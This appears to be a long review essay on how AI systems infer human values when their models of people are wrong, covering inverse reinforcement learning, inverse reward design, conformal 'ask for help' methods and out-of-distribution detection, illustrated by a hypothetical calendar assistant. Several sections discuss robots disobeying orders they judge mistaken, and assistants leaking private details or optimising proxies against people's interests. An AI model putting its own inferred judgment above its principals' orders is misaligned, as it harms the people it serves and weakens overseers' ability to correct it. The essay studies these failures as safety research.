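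Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that the sensible explanation of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that the sensible explanation would have to specify the exact size of every bias, and that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of the questions. The reversal does not depend on this conjecture, but both results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any explanation can be the shortest.

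The paper also does not rule out machines learning values. People often agree when they judge what others want and when others have made mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Designers could build such assumptions into a system, but if one were false, the system would not correct it by watching the manager for longer.

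In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano examines the plan of having an AI observe what a user says and does, infer her preferences and act on them. The "easy" version of the problem assumes the AI has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. Even then, it is hard to find a policy better than the human behaviour the AI learns from. If the user is a manager who sometimes double-books meetings, a perfect model of her would predict the double bookings as accurately as her good decisions. To do better than she does, the AI has to know which of her actions were mistakes, and it can't learn this just by predicting her actions more accurately.

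Systems that act on people as well as watching them can also distort the evidence they learn from. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study agents that update a possibly wrong model while acting on it, and note that their actions sometimes never settle. Settling can be bad too, because once the assistant sends every file through the fastest service, the manager no longer makes the choices that might have corrected the assistant. Armstrong and Mindermann describe software that shows people manipulative adverts and then concludes from the sales that they really like the products.

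### How much an error in the model matters

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some extent, so it matters which errors are harmless. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study this question for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the types of misspecification that each standard model of behaviour can tolerate.

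A small example shows why the type of error matters. Suppose a form has a box, ticked by default, that sends a client automatic updates. The manager slightly prefers not to send them, so sending has a reward 0.2 lower than not sending. If she chose by reward alone, with β at 1, she would leave the box ticked 45% of the time. But she tends to leave defaults alone, which affects her choices as much as adding 0.6 to the reward for sending, so she actually leaves it ticked 60% of the time.

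An assistant that knows nothing about defaults concludes that sending is worth 0.4 more to her than not sending. This is the opposite of her actual preference, and more data will only make the assistant more confident. Now suppose that she has no such habit, and the assistant's only error is to assume that β is 2. It would infer a difference of −0.1 instead of −0.2, so it would correctly conclude that she prefers not sending but underestimate how strongly. That is enough for choosing between sending and not sending, but it could mislead the assistant when it has to weigh the updates against something else.

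Steinhardt and Evans point out that misspecification can enter in places other than the model of bias, for example when a system has only short-term data on each person. A week of records might show the manager accepting late meetings every day, without showing whether she enjoys them or is putting up with them to earn a long holiday. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system knows a person's entire policy, which would remove this problem, but no real system has that knowledge. The system also has to infer her beliefs. If she once named the clinic to a client because she thought he already knew, an assistant that misses this will conclude that she doesn't mind disclosing it. Steinhardt had argued earlier that machine learning is good at predicting what we can observe, but less helpful for inferring the unobserved causes.

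Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate a model of people must be for the inferred reward to be accurate. They first found that they could construct small biases in behaviour that led to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

The Boltzmann formula shows one way this could happen. If someone picks one option over another 99.9% of the time, the formula implies a reward difference of 6.9 when β is 1. At 99.9999%, the difference is 13.8. A change in behaviour of less than a tenth of a percentage point doubles the inferred difference, which grows without limit as the rate approaches 100%.

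Hong and Bhatia put more weight on their second result. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human, and they checked this in control tasks with both simulated and human data. If so, better psychology should reliably lead to better inferences. The form with the ticked box fits this pattern. The assistant's estimate is off by 0.6, exactly the strength of the habit it ignored, and a model that captured half of the habit would halve the error. But its estimate would then still be 0.1 in favour of sending, so it would keep sending updates she doesn't want. A guarantee that errors shrink as models improve is a good reason to study people more closely, but a particular system can't use it to work out how wrong it is today.

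*Human irrationality* (2021) also supports the case for better models of people. It compares a system that knows which type of irrationality a simulated person has with one that always assumes the Boltzmann model. The harm from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between the types of irrationality, some of which even made rewards easier to infer. For example, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a distant one. A system that assumes the Boltzmann model takes her walk as evidence that the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one. Her short sight does little harm to the system's inferences if it knows about it.

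### What optimisation does with the error

The harm a wrong reward function does depends on how far the system optimises it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who give the example of a recommendation system that sacrifices diversity for revenue, describe the conditions under which the loss has no limit. If the system's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that people care about but the reward function omits ends up at its minimum. That may be tolerable, since some minimums are not very bad.

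The loss can be unlimited only if two conditions hold. First, for any given level of value, the states that are possible and at least that good must form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less, or requires giving up more of the others. It fails if, for example, giving up a unit of privacy always gains a unit of convenience and the manager values them equally, because the assistant could then give up any amount of privacy without making her worse off overall.

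*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses when maximising a simplified measure of value does harm, and treats this as a problem for applying decision theory. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only reward functions that completely omit something people care about. A reward function could include everything people care about and still get the trade-offs wrong.

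Cross and colleagues consider states in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. They prove that, when the range of possible states is bounded, any such state can be the top choice of some reward function that rises with every attribute. In their example, an AI buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. Its reward rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

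The calendar assistant illustrates how the two results fit together. Let x be convenience and y be privacy, both zero in an ordinary week. The manager values them equally, so her total is x + y. Suppose resources are limited so that eˣ + eʸ can be at most 2. Each further gain in convenience then requires giving up more privacy than the last. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of x and y.

| Weight on privacy | Convenience | Privacy | Her total |
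|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.18 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| 10% | 0.59 | −1.61 | −1.02 |
| 1% | 0.68 | −3.91 | −3.23 |
| 0% | approaches 0.69 | falls without limit | falls without limit |

Modest errors in the weight do her very little harm here. Omitting privacy does much more, because the assistant will then give up any amount of it for a tiny gain in convenience. The numbers would differ for other trade-offs, and Cross and colleagues allow for much stranger reward functions than a weighted sum.

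The same arithmetic shows how false confidence increases her loss. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that she values privacy as much as convenience and a 90% chance that she doesn't care about it at all. If it maximises the average reward, it gives privacy a tenth of the weight of convenience, and she loses about 1.1. If misleading evidence had lowered that 10% to 1 in 2,400, she would lose about 6.4.

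Weights can also go wrong when a system mistakes a means for an end. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else, or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large true reward of M. After reaching the terminal goal, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. A slightly wrong reward function also rewards the instrumental goal, so an agent that stays there averages M/20 per step. If each visit to the terminal goal took a thousand steps, moving on would average only about M/1,000. The agent therefore never moves on. An assistant could easily learn such a reward from people. Someone saving for a house makes a deposit every month, and a system that gives the deposits even a little value of their own might keep her saving forever.

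Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out that the system could prevent the unlimited loss by keeping every omitted attribute unchanged, because any gain in its reward would then be a real gain. They admit this is hard to do when the omitted attributes are many and unknown.

The other remedy is for a person, such as the manager, to keep revising the reward function. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the system might wreck an attribute the reward function omits, for a negligible gain, before she can react. The only safe instruction is then to switch it off immediately. Revision is more promising if the system sacrifices omitted attributes only when doing so really serves the rewarded ones. The manager can then reward whatever matters most to her at the moment, let the assistant make small improvements, and change the reward function before the assistant goes too far. This works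 only if the assistant changes things slowly enough for her to keep up. She also has to notice that privacy is declining, and the evidence may be in messages she never reads.

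## Ways for a system to notice that its model has failed

The assistant that is 99.96% sure the manager wants speed has some evidence against this in its own records. If she wanted speed, we would expect her to pick service A about 40 times out of 50, but she picked it 35 times. The posterior does not reflect this shortfall, but a predictive check would detect it by comparing the choices the favoured hypothesis predicts with the choices she made.

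Chance alone can produce a shortfall. For 50 choices at 80%, the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 2.8, so a shortfall of 5 is about 1.8 standard deviations. Someone who wanted speed would pick A 35 times or fewer about 6% of the time, so this shortfall is little cause for concern. After 200 choices in the same proportion, the shortfall is 20 and the standard deviation is 5.7. The shortfall is then 3.5 standard deviations, which chance would produce less than one time in a thousand.

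| Choices | A picked | A expected if she wants speed | Misfit (standard deviations) | Odds of speed over low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 0.8 | 5 to 1 |
| 30 | 21 | 24 | 1.4 | 107 to 1 |
| 50 | 35 | 40 | 1.8 | 2,400 to 1 |
| 200 | 140 | 160 | 3.5 | 33 trillion to 1 |

The misfit grows with the square root of the number of choices, while the odds grow exponentially. The assistant is 99% sure of speed after about 30 choices, but the misfit doesn't reach two standard deviations until 64 choices, or three until 144. If the assistant takes over the choice of service as soon as it is 99% sure, the misfit never grows large enough to warn it.

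A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but more false ones. If the assistant tracked 1,000 of the manager's habits and was right about all of them, about 45 would still differ from its predictions by more than two standard deviations. Even a correct warning would show only that speed is a poor explanation and wouldn't identify privacy as a better one.

Some wrong hypotheses always pass this check. If 80% of her files were sensitive instead of 70%, she would pick A exactly as often as speed predicts, and counting more of her choices would not reveal the mistake. The assistant could find it almost immediately by sorting the files by content, since she uses A for every sensitive file and B for all the others. But an assistant that has never considered privacy has no particular reason to sort them that way.

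### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

Systems that track their uncertainty about a person's objective usually estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), which extends a 2018 paper, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues try to make this check using β, the rationality parameter in the Boltzmann model.

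Researchers normally fix β in advance, but here the robot infers it along with the reward function. It infers a high β for a hypothesis that makes the person's behaviour look deliberate. If her behaviour looks random under every hypothesis, it infers a low β for all of them, which suggests that the hypotheses omit whatever she cares about. Bobu and colleagues keep the overall size of the reward weights fixed so that the values of β are comparable across hypotheses.

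The researchers tested this on a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's hypotheses covered efficient movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand to demonstrate what they wanted.

| What people demonstrated | On the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right hypothesis, with high confidence, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
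| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every hypothesis |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that the laptop mattered |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Little from a single demonstration, but the right hypothesis from all twelve |

The third row is the worrying one because the robot had a good explanation that was false. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it away from the laptop. The manager's files pose the same problem, because the more private service is also the faster one. In the fourth row, the robot had the right feature but the wrong idea of a good demonstration. By its measure, the cup should drop to table height at once, so when most people lowered it gradually, their demonstrations looked like noise.

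In a separate study, twelve people pushed the arm to correct it while it was moving. Full inference would have been too slow, so the robot compared each push with the smallest push that would have changed the features it knew about by the same amount. For example, a robot might know about a cup's height but not its tilt. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes down with close to the smallest push needed. Someone turning the cup upright also changes its height slightly, but pushes much harder than that change requires. The robot treats this second push as poorly explained by the features it knows and adjusts its reward weights less.

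When the robot lacked the feature people were correcting, this method led to significantly better behaviour than learning equally from every push. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't find the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because discounting a correction the robot can't explain keeps it from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

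Discounting such corrections could be a bad policy for the calendar assistant. If the manager keeps deleting lines about the clinic and no hypothesis about scheduling explains why, those deletions are some of the most useful evidence the assistant has. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification when β is low for every hypothesis, which suits this case much better.

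The assistant still cannot tell from a low β whether its model is missing a value or is wrong about how people act. A small misfit can also look like carelessness. If speed makes service A worth 1 point more than B, a β of 1.39 predicts that the manager picks A 80% of the time, and a β of 0.85 predicts 70%. By lowering β, the assistant can match her overall rate perfectly and conclude that she wants speed but is a bit careless. Bobu and colleagues think this may be the biggest limitation of their method. The problem gets worse as the list of hypotheses gets richer, because some hypothesis can nearly always explain a single action. The robot then needs plenty of varied evidence to rule out every wrong explanation.

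### Orders that no weighting explains

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses a person's orders to look for features missing from a robot's model. A feature is a quality of an option, such as speed or cost, that the reward function can weight. The robot infers the person's preferences from her orders, then either obeys the latest one or does something it expects her to like better. The paper proves that if she sometimes makes mistakes, an ideal robot with a correct model does better than one that always obeys.

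Their simulations show that a robot's performance depends heavily on whether its model is correct. Robots with extra, irrelevant features still did better than robots that followed every order, and they obeyed more often than robots with exactly the right features. Robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and some did worse than if they had followed every order.

To detect a failed model, Milli and colleagues use a property of robots that rely on maximum likelihood, which adopt the weights that make the orders so far most probable. After a single order, such a robot can usually find weights that make the order the best option, so it obeys. Occasionally no such weights exist. Suppose one file service scores 1 on both speed and cheapness, another scores 0 on both, and a third scores −1 on both. No weighting of speed and cheapness makes the second service the best,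 so a manager who asks for it has either made a mistake or cares about something else.

The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless. For each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed had it received no other orders. If it would often have disobeyed, its list of features is probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

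But the test can miss small omissions. The simulated person chose among ten options, each described by ten features. Barring exact coincidences, nine features are enough to make any of the ten options the best under some weighting, so a robot that lacked one feature would always pass. The test also works only for maximum-likelihood robots, because an ideal Bayesian robot uses its prior as well, which may give it good reason to disobey a first order even when its features are complete.

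Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. This is sensible for reducing mistakes, but it worsens the problem that Bobu and colleagues describe. Each added feature makes it less likely that one is missing, but also makes a missing one harder to notice.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The methods so far need a person to choose, push or give an order. If the assistant learns from the manager's reaction only after naming the clinic, the client already knows. Out-of-distribution detection works before the system acts. It scores how much a new input, such as a client's message, differs from the training data. If the score is above a threshold, the assistant can ask before replying.

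Detection is difficult because the detector must recognise kinds of input that were absent from its training, and these could be almost anything. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when this is possible, using the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In this theory, a problem is learnable if a learner with enough examples will, with high probability, get close to the best achievable result. The paper gives a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet, and proves that detection is not learnable in some scenarios.

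None of the messages in the assistant's records mentions a hospital. The manager may have hospital clients that haven't written yet, in which case a message from one would be ordinary, or a hospital may be something quite new. The records are the same either way, so a detector trained on them must treat the message the same way in both cases and will be wrong in one.

Fang and colleagues note that some of the conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more hopeful in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They observe that detectors work reasonably well in practice despite the very pessimistic theory, and they attribute part of the difference to the theory's use of uniform learnability, which requires a single number of training examples to be enough for every version of the problem. Under non-uniform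 learnability, a weaker requirement that lets this number vary, several of the negative results become positive, and Garov and Chaudhuri give algorithms for the learnable cases.

This is encouraging about what detectors can eventually learn, but less useful for deciding when to trust one. If the number of examples needed depends on facts the assistant doesn't have, the assistant can't tell from its own records whether it has seen enough.

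False alarms are also a serious problem when the cases to be detected are rare. Suppose the assistant writes 40 messages a day, and 2 in 1,000 raise a question of privacy. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would raise about 52 alarms in 25 days, about 50 of them false. The manager might well start approving messages without reading them.

Many of those false alarms would involve messages that really are unfamiliar. A client's message might be the first in Portuguese, for example, but replying to it may raise no question about the manager's values. A detector of this kind measures novelty, which is only loosely related to whether the assistant understands what she wants.

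### Asking when several actions remain plausible

Conformal prediction is a principled way to set a threshold. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot controlled by a language model should ask a person. In one example, someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

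The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each of the five a probability. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so the researchers collect 400 example scenarios, label the right option in each, and record the probability the model gave that option. For a success rate of 85%, they rank the recorded probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 341st as the threshold. This rank is slightly above 85% of 400 to allow for the limited sample.

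Suppose the threshold turns out to be 0.2, so in a new scenario the robot keeps every option with at least that probability. If the plastic bowl gets 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, it keeps both and asks which one the person meant. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, it keeps only the plastic bowl and goes ahead without asking.

The options the robot keeps are guaranteed to include the right one at least 85% of the time, provided that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the 400 examples. That figure is an average over the sets of examples that could have been collected, so Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold a little to make the guarantee hold with 99% probability for the particular set they collected. The guarantee extends to completing tasks if the person answers faithfully, the text describes the objects correctly and the robot can carry out the steps it chooses.

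The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. With a worse model, the robot asks for help more often but does not fail more often. In a kitchen task, the robot asked for help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2. With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to favour the last two options whatever they were, the robot still met the target but asked for help 86% of the time.

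In a test where a real robot arm sorted toy food to suit a simulated person's tastes, KnowNo succeeded in 74% of trials, against a target of 75%. A robot that never asked for help succeeded in 38%. KnowNo needed help at least once in 92% of trials, while a simpler rule using the same probabilities needed it in all of them.

The fifth option is useful because it lets the robot represent the possibility that its list is incomplete. The calendar assistant's hypotheses about speed and cost include no such option. But the same language model still assigns the fifth option's probability, and the guarantee covers cases where the list is incomplete only as part of the overall average.

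As with calibration, that average can hide failures on the rare messages that raise a question of privacy. A stricter guarantee doesn't help much. With 400 examples, the method can guarantee at most about 99.75% unless the assistant keeps every option and asks every time. Guaranteeing 99.9% would take at least 999 examples, and only about two of 999 typical messages would concern privacy.

The guarantee also stops holding when the distribution changes. After the manager moves to the firm where clients can read her calendar, the assistant can keep using the old threshold, and nothing in the calculation will show that the guaranteed success rate no longer applies.

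### Concepts that come apart

The move may also change what the assistant's concepts mean in practice. At the old firm, the manager always entered her medical appointments in the calendar in full. The assistant could have learned that details may go in the calendar, or that they may go wherever only colleagues can read them. Both rules fit two years of records perfectly. But people other than colleagues can read the new firm's calendar, so only the first rule allows the details there.

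Stuart Armstrong calls this model splintering. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, including Armstrong, describe it in their primer *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) as a ubiquitous problem in which features or concepts shift as the world changes. They propose to solve it with concept extrapolation, the ability to safely extend a concept, feature or goal defined in one context to a more general one. They argue that AI alignment requires this ability.

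In AXRP's *18* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Armstrong places new situations on a continuum of difficulty. At one end is a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car. At the other are extreme changes of ontology (the basic categories a system uses to describe the world), where it may be very unclear how to extend the old concept. An out-of-distribution detector might flag the car because of its colour, but a system looking for splintering would ignore it, since every reasonable way of extending the concept gives the same answer.

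To use this as a warning, the assistant has to keep several rules that fit the old records, instead of settling on whichever one it learned first. In a new situation, it applies each rule. If they agree, it can act. If they disagree, it can ask, or look for an action that all of them permit. At the new firm, it would notice that its two calendar rules disagree, and it could write "unavailable" until the manager answers.

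The assistant can also use the disagreement to choose its questions. Suppose everyone who read the old calendar was an employee, worked in the same building, had signed a confidentiality agreement and never dealt with clients. Any of these four facts might explain why the manager was comfortable. If she is applying just one of them, a question about a reader who meets only two of the conditions would eliminate half the candidates, and a second question could identify the right one.

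An ordinary ensemble might not reveal a conflict between rules that fit the old examples equally well but diverge on new ones, because its members may all learn the same rule. Developers would have to search deliberately for such rules.

A search for such rules would find far too many. "Details may go in the calendar, except on the first Thursday after a change of employer" also fits every old record. If the assistant took all rules like this seriously, some of them would disagree about every new situation, and it would never stop asking. It needs some way to set aside the silly ones. Preferring simpler rules helps a little, but the assistant already needs some knowledge of what people value to decide that a reader's identity might matter to the manager, while the day of the week does not.

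Sometimes the manager's own concept splinters too. She may never have had to decide whether "private" means hidden from clients or hidden from everyone outside her family. The conflict between the assistant's rules would then show that she hasn't settled her preference, rather than that the assistant has failed to learn it.

### Checking the detector

Bobu and colleagues used labelled examples to train their robot to recognise physical corrections that its model explained poorly. They could label the examples because they had told each person what to correct and knew which features the robot had. Someone building the same detector for the calendar assistant would need examples of corrections that involve values missing from the assistant's list, and would have to know which values were missing to label them. The detector might work well on omissions like those in the examples and fail on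 others.

A developer could train a second detector to detect when the first is unreliable, but it would also learn from limited examples, as would any detector placed above it. The chain has to stop at an assumption that a person made and the system cannot check. KnowNo relies on the assumption that new tasks will resemble the 400 examples, and the test on ten orders relies on the assumption that the person usually picks good options.

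Combining detectors is more promising if they fail in different situations. If five detectors each missed 20% of the situations in which something unknown was at stake, and their misses were independent, all five would miss only about 1 in 3,000 of those situations. But the misses are unlikely to be independent if the detectors learn from the same records. As with Afrin and Shihab's judges, agreement among the detectors can't reveal an error they all share.

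A conflict of values can also arise in a situation that looks ordinary. When the client asks to meet on Thursday afternoon, the assistant has handled hundreds of similar requests, so an out-of-distribution detector does not flag this one. The manager hasn't reacted yet, so there is no misfit to measure and no correction to explain. Past clients responded well to being given a reason, so the friendlier message, which includes one, might get a probability of 97% and be the only option above the threshold. If all of the assistant's rules concern timing and politeness, they also support that message. The assistant names the oncology clinic, and it may get no sign that its model was missing something until the client has read the message and responded.

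## Decision rules that keep a system to actions it understands

An assistant that suspects a gap in its understanding still needs a rule for acting on that suspicion. Suppose the manager asks it to arrange meetings with fewer emails. It could send every client a weekly list of her commitments, which it has never done, so that they can propose times. Or it could keep offering each client two free slots, as it has for two years, but word the offers more clearly. It scores both plans under three reward hypotheses.

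| Reward hypothesis | Probability | Novel plan: send the list | Familiar plan: offer two slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| She mostly wants to save time | 60% | 10 | 3 |
| She mostly wants clients to feel well treated | 35% | 10 | 4 |
| She wants to keep her appointments private | 5% | −100 | 2 |
| Average | | 4.5 | 3.3 |

An assistant that maximises average reward sends the list. An assistant that follows a worst-case rule compares the lowest scores, −100 for the list and 2 for the slots, and picks the slots. An assistant that caps the probability of harm, for example by rejecting any plan with more than a 1% chance of a negative score, also picks the slots.

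The average is unreliable here because a small change in the probabilities can reverse which plan ranks higher. If the privacy hypothesis had a probability of 6.2% instead of 5%, and the probabilities of the other two shrank in proportion, the familiar plan would have the higher average. Few systems could estimate the probability of a rarely tested value that precisely.

The worst-case rule does not account for probabilities, so one far-fetched hypothesis can rule out any plan. The cap does not account for the size of the harm, so with a limit of 10% it would allow the list even if the −100 were −1,000,000. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) offers a compromise by giving harm more weight than benefit. If we count any score below zero as harm, the list causes 5 points of harm on average, and an extra weight of a quarter on harm is enough to make the familiar plan win.

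Caution lowers the average score by 1.2 points in this example. The manager would notice a larger loss, because there is a 95% chance that privacy isn't her concern, and in that case the familiar plan is 6 or 7 points worse.

Suppose the assistant has overlooked a fourth hypothesis, that the manager is having medical treatment and needs her free afternoons for rest, so offering them to clients scores −50. The familiar plan's lowest score under the listed hypotheses is still 2, and its probability of harm is still zero. Any rule that uses only those hypotheses gives the same answer whether or not the fourth is true. Adding a catch-all hypothesis called "something else" wouldn't fix this unless the assistant could also score each plan under it.

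### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A system can sometimes work out what is missing from its reward function by considering the situations its designer had in mind. In the main example in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a designer wants a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her function doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the function literally will cross lava if that is the shortest route.

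In inverse reward design, the robot treats the function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she tends to write functions that produce good behaviour, by her own standards, in the environment she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average true reward the robot would earn by following the stated function in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Combining this likelihood with a prior gives a posterior over her true reward function.

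Suppose the training map has one route over dirt and one over grass, and her function sends the robot over dirt. The route she prefers is worth 2 to her and the other 0. With β at 1 and equal priors, the calculation gives these results.

| Possible true reward function | Chance she writes a function that favours dirt | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers dirt, doesn't mind lava | 88% | 47% |
| Prefers dirt, strongly dislikes lava | 88% | 47% |
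| Prefers grass | 12% | 6% |

The robot has learned that she probably prefers dirt. It has learned nothing about lava, because the training map contained none and her attitude to lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour there. Separating what was learned from what was never tested addresses the ambiguity in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, where a weight of zero could mean either that people don't care about something or that nobody thought about it. If a feature never varied in training, the robot treats that feature's weight as uncertain.

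Exact calculation is impractical because, for each possible true reward, the robot must consider every function the designer might have written and plan a route for each function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One samples a limited number of alternative functions. The other treats the route produced by the stated function as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, then uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

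They tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. In the easier version, the robot could recognise lava as a separate terrain. In the harder one, it saw 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and it had no label for lava. The designer's function gave 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass.

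Robots that used inverse reward design crossed lava less often than those that optimised the reward function as written, even when lava had no label. But every method did much worse when the reward function relied on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target. The classifier had to assign lava to one of the three, and if it assigned lava to "target", the robot lost the information that the square was unusual.

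In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The designer's function relied on one sensor, but a function that relied on the other would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

To be cautious in this way, a robot needs a suitable decision rule as well as a posterior. If it thinks lava is as likely to be good as bad, the average weight on lava is zero, so a robot that maximises average reward ignores lava. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which infers a posterior from several reward functions written for separate environments, plans with this average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of reward functions from the posterior and chose the route with the highest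 worst-case reward. This worked better when they took the worst case separately at each step, because it was then enough for one sampled function to penalise lava, whereas judging whole routes required a single function to capture the worst case for every terrain.

Another problem with worst-case planning is that its answer depends on where zero is set under each hypothesis. That choice is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every plan's score under one hypothesis doesn't change which plan scores highest under it. Suppose the assistant subtracts the score of the novel plan, sending the list, from both plans' scores under each of the manager's three hypotheses. Sending the list then always scores 0, while the familiar plan, offering slots, scores −7, −6 and 102. The worst case for offering slots is −7, so the rule selects sending the list. If the assistant sets the familiar plan to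 zero instead, sending the list scores 7, 6 and −102, so the rule selects offering slots.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The best was the average of what the robot would encounter on the training map, probably because the test maps were so similar to it. Worst-case planning is therefore cautious only relative to a reference point, and a person has to choose one that is safe.

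Avoiding the unfamiliar also makes the robot miss good opportunities. A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer would be a better use of the posterior. They also acknowledged that the method needs a reasonable approximation to the true reward among its hypotheses. If the robot saw only the colour values of each square and could score squares only by a weighted sum of those values, probably no set of weights would match what the designer wanted.

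### Discounting uncertain rewards

A gentler approach is to keep the average but reduce it when the evidence is unreliable. The discounting method that Singha proposes does this. With the settings in the main experiments, the rule is

score = average value ÷ (1 + ensemble disagreement + annotator disagreement)

where each disagreement is a standard deviation. Suppose we use the spread across the manager's three hypotheses as the ensemble disagreement and ignore the annotators. Sending the list has a standard deviation of about 24, so its 4.5 becomes 0.18. Offering slots has one of about 0.56, so its 3.3 becomes 2.1, and the assistant offers slots.

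When every option is bad, the formula raises the scores of uncertain options instead of lowering them. An option certain to be worth −5 scores −5, but one that averages −10 with a standard deviation of 24 scores −0.4 and ranks higher. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only when the average is positive.

The simplest experiment used a six-by-six grid. An agent could walk to a goal worth 10 or repeatedly visit a trap that appeared to be worth 4 but was harmful. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, and an episode lasted at most 40 steps. After 500 episodes of training, the versions of the agent differed widely.

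| What the agent used | Visits to the trap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 16.2 |
| Both kinds of uncertainty, measured but not used to discount | 13.5 |
| Discounting by annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounting by ensemble disagreement only | 4 |
| Discounting by both | about 0 |

Measuring uncertainty made little difference until the agent acted on it. But the trap was easy to detect in this simulation, because one of the three simulated annotators was five times as noisy there as elsewhere, so disagreement between annotators reliably marked it.

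The reported results don't make clear how useful the cautious agent remained. Its true return was −4.0, exactly what an agent would get by using all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Its observed return was 9.1, about what it would get by walking straight there. Singha gives the gap between the two returns as 3.2, but these figures differ by 13.1. The method also required two to three times as much computation for training.

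### Conservative concepts and plans

These methods all depend on hypotheses or disagreements that the system already has. Yudkowsky's proposal in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on the former online encyclopedia Arbital, relies more on examples of what people have accepted. If someone tells a system that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category of numbers and that 4, 14 and 28 don't, several rules for the category fit those examples.

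| Rule | New numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹ |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15 and 17 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 11 and 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | None |

A learner that prefers simplicity picks the first rule. A conservative learner looks for a fairly simple rule that accepts as little as possible, so it would pick one of the middle two. It avoids the last rule, which only lists examples, because a list is not simple and would never allow it to do anything new.

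Yudkowsky applies this to making a burrito that is safe to eat. If a system sees five burritos and five other things, the simplest rule that separates them may allow a poisoned burrito. Showing it a burrito that contains botulinum toxin may not teach it to avoid ricin, and showing it ricin may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. But none of the five good burritos contained poison, so a narrow rule based on what they had in common might exclude all three poisons, even if nobody had thought of them. The rule must describe the burritos themselves, not pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

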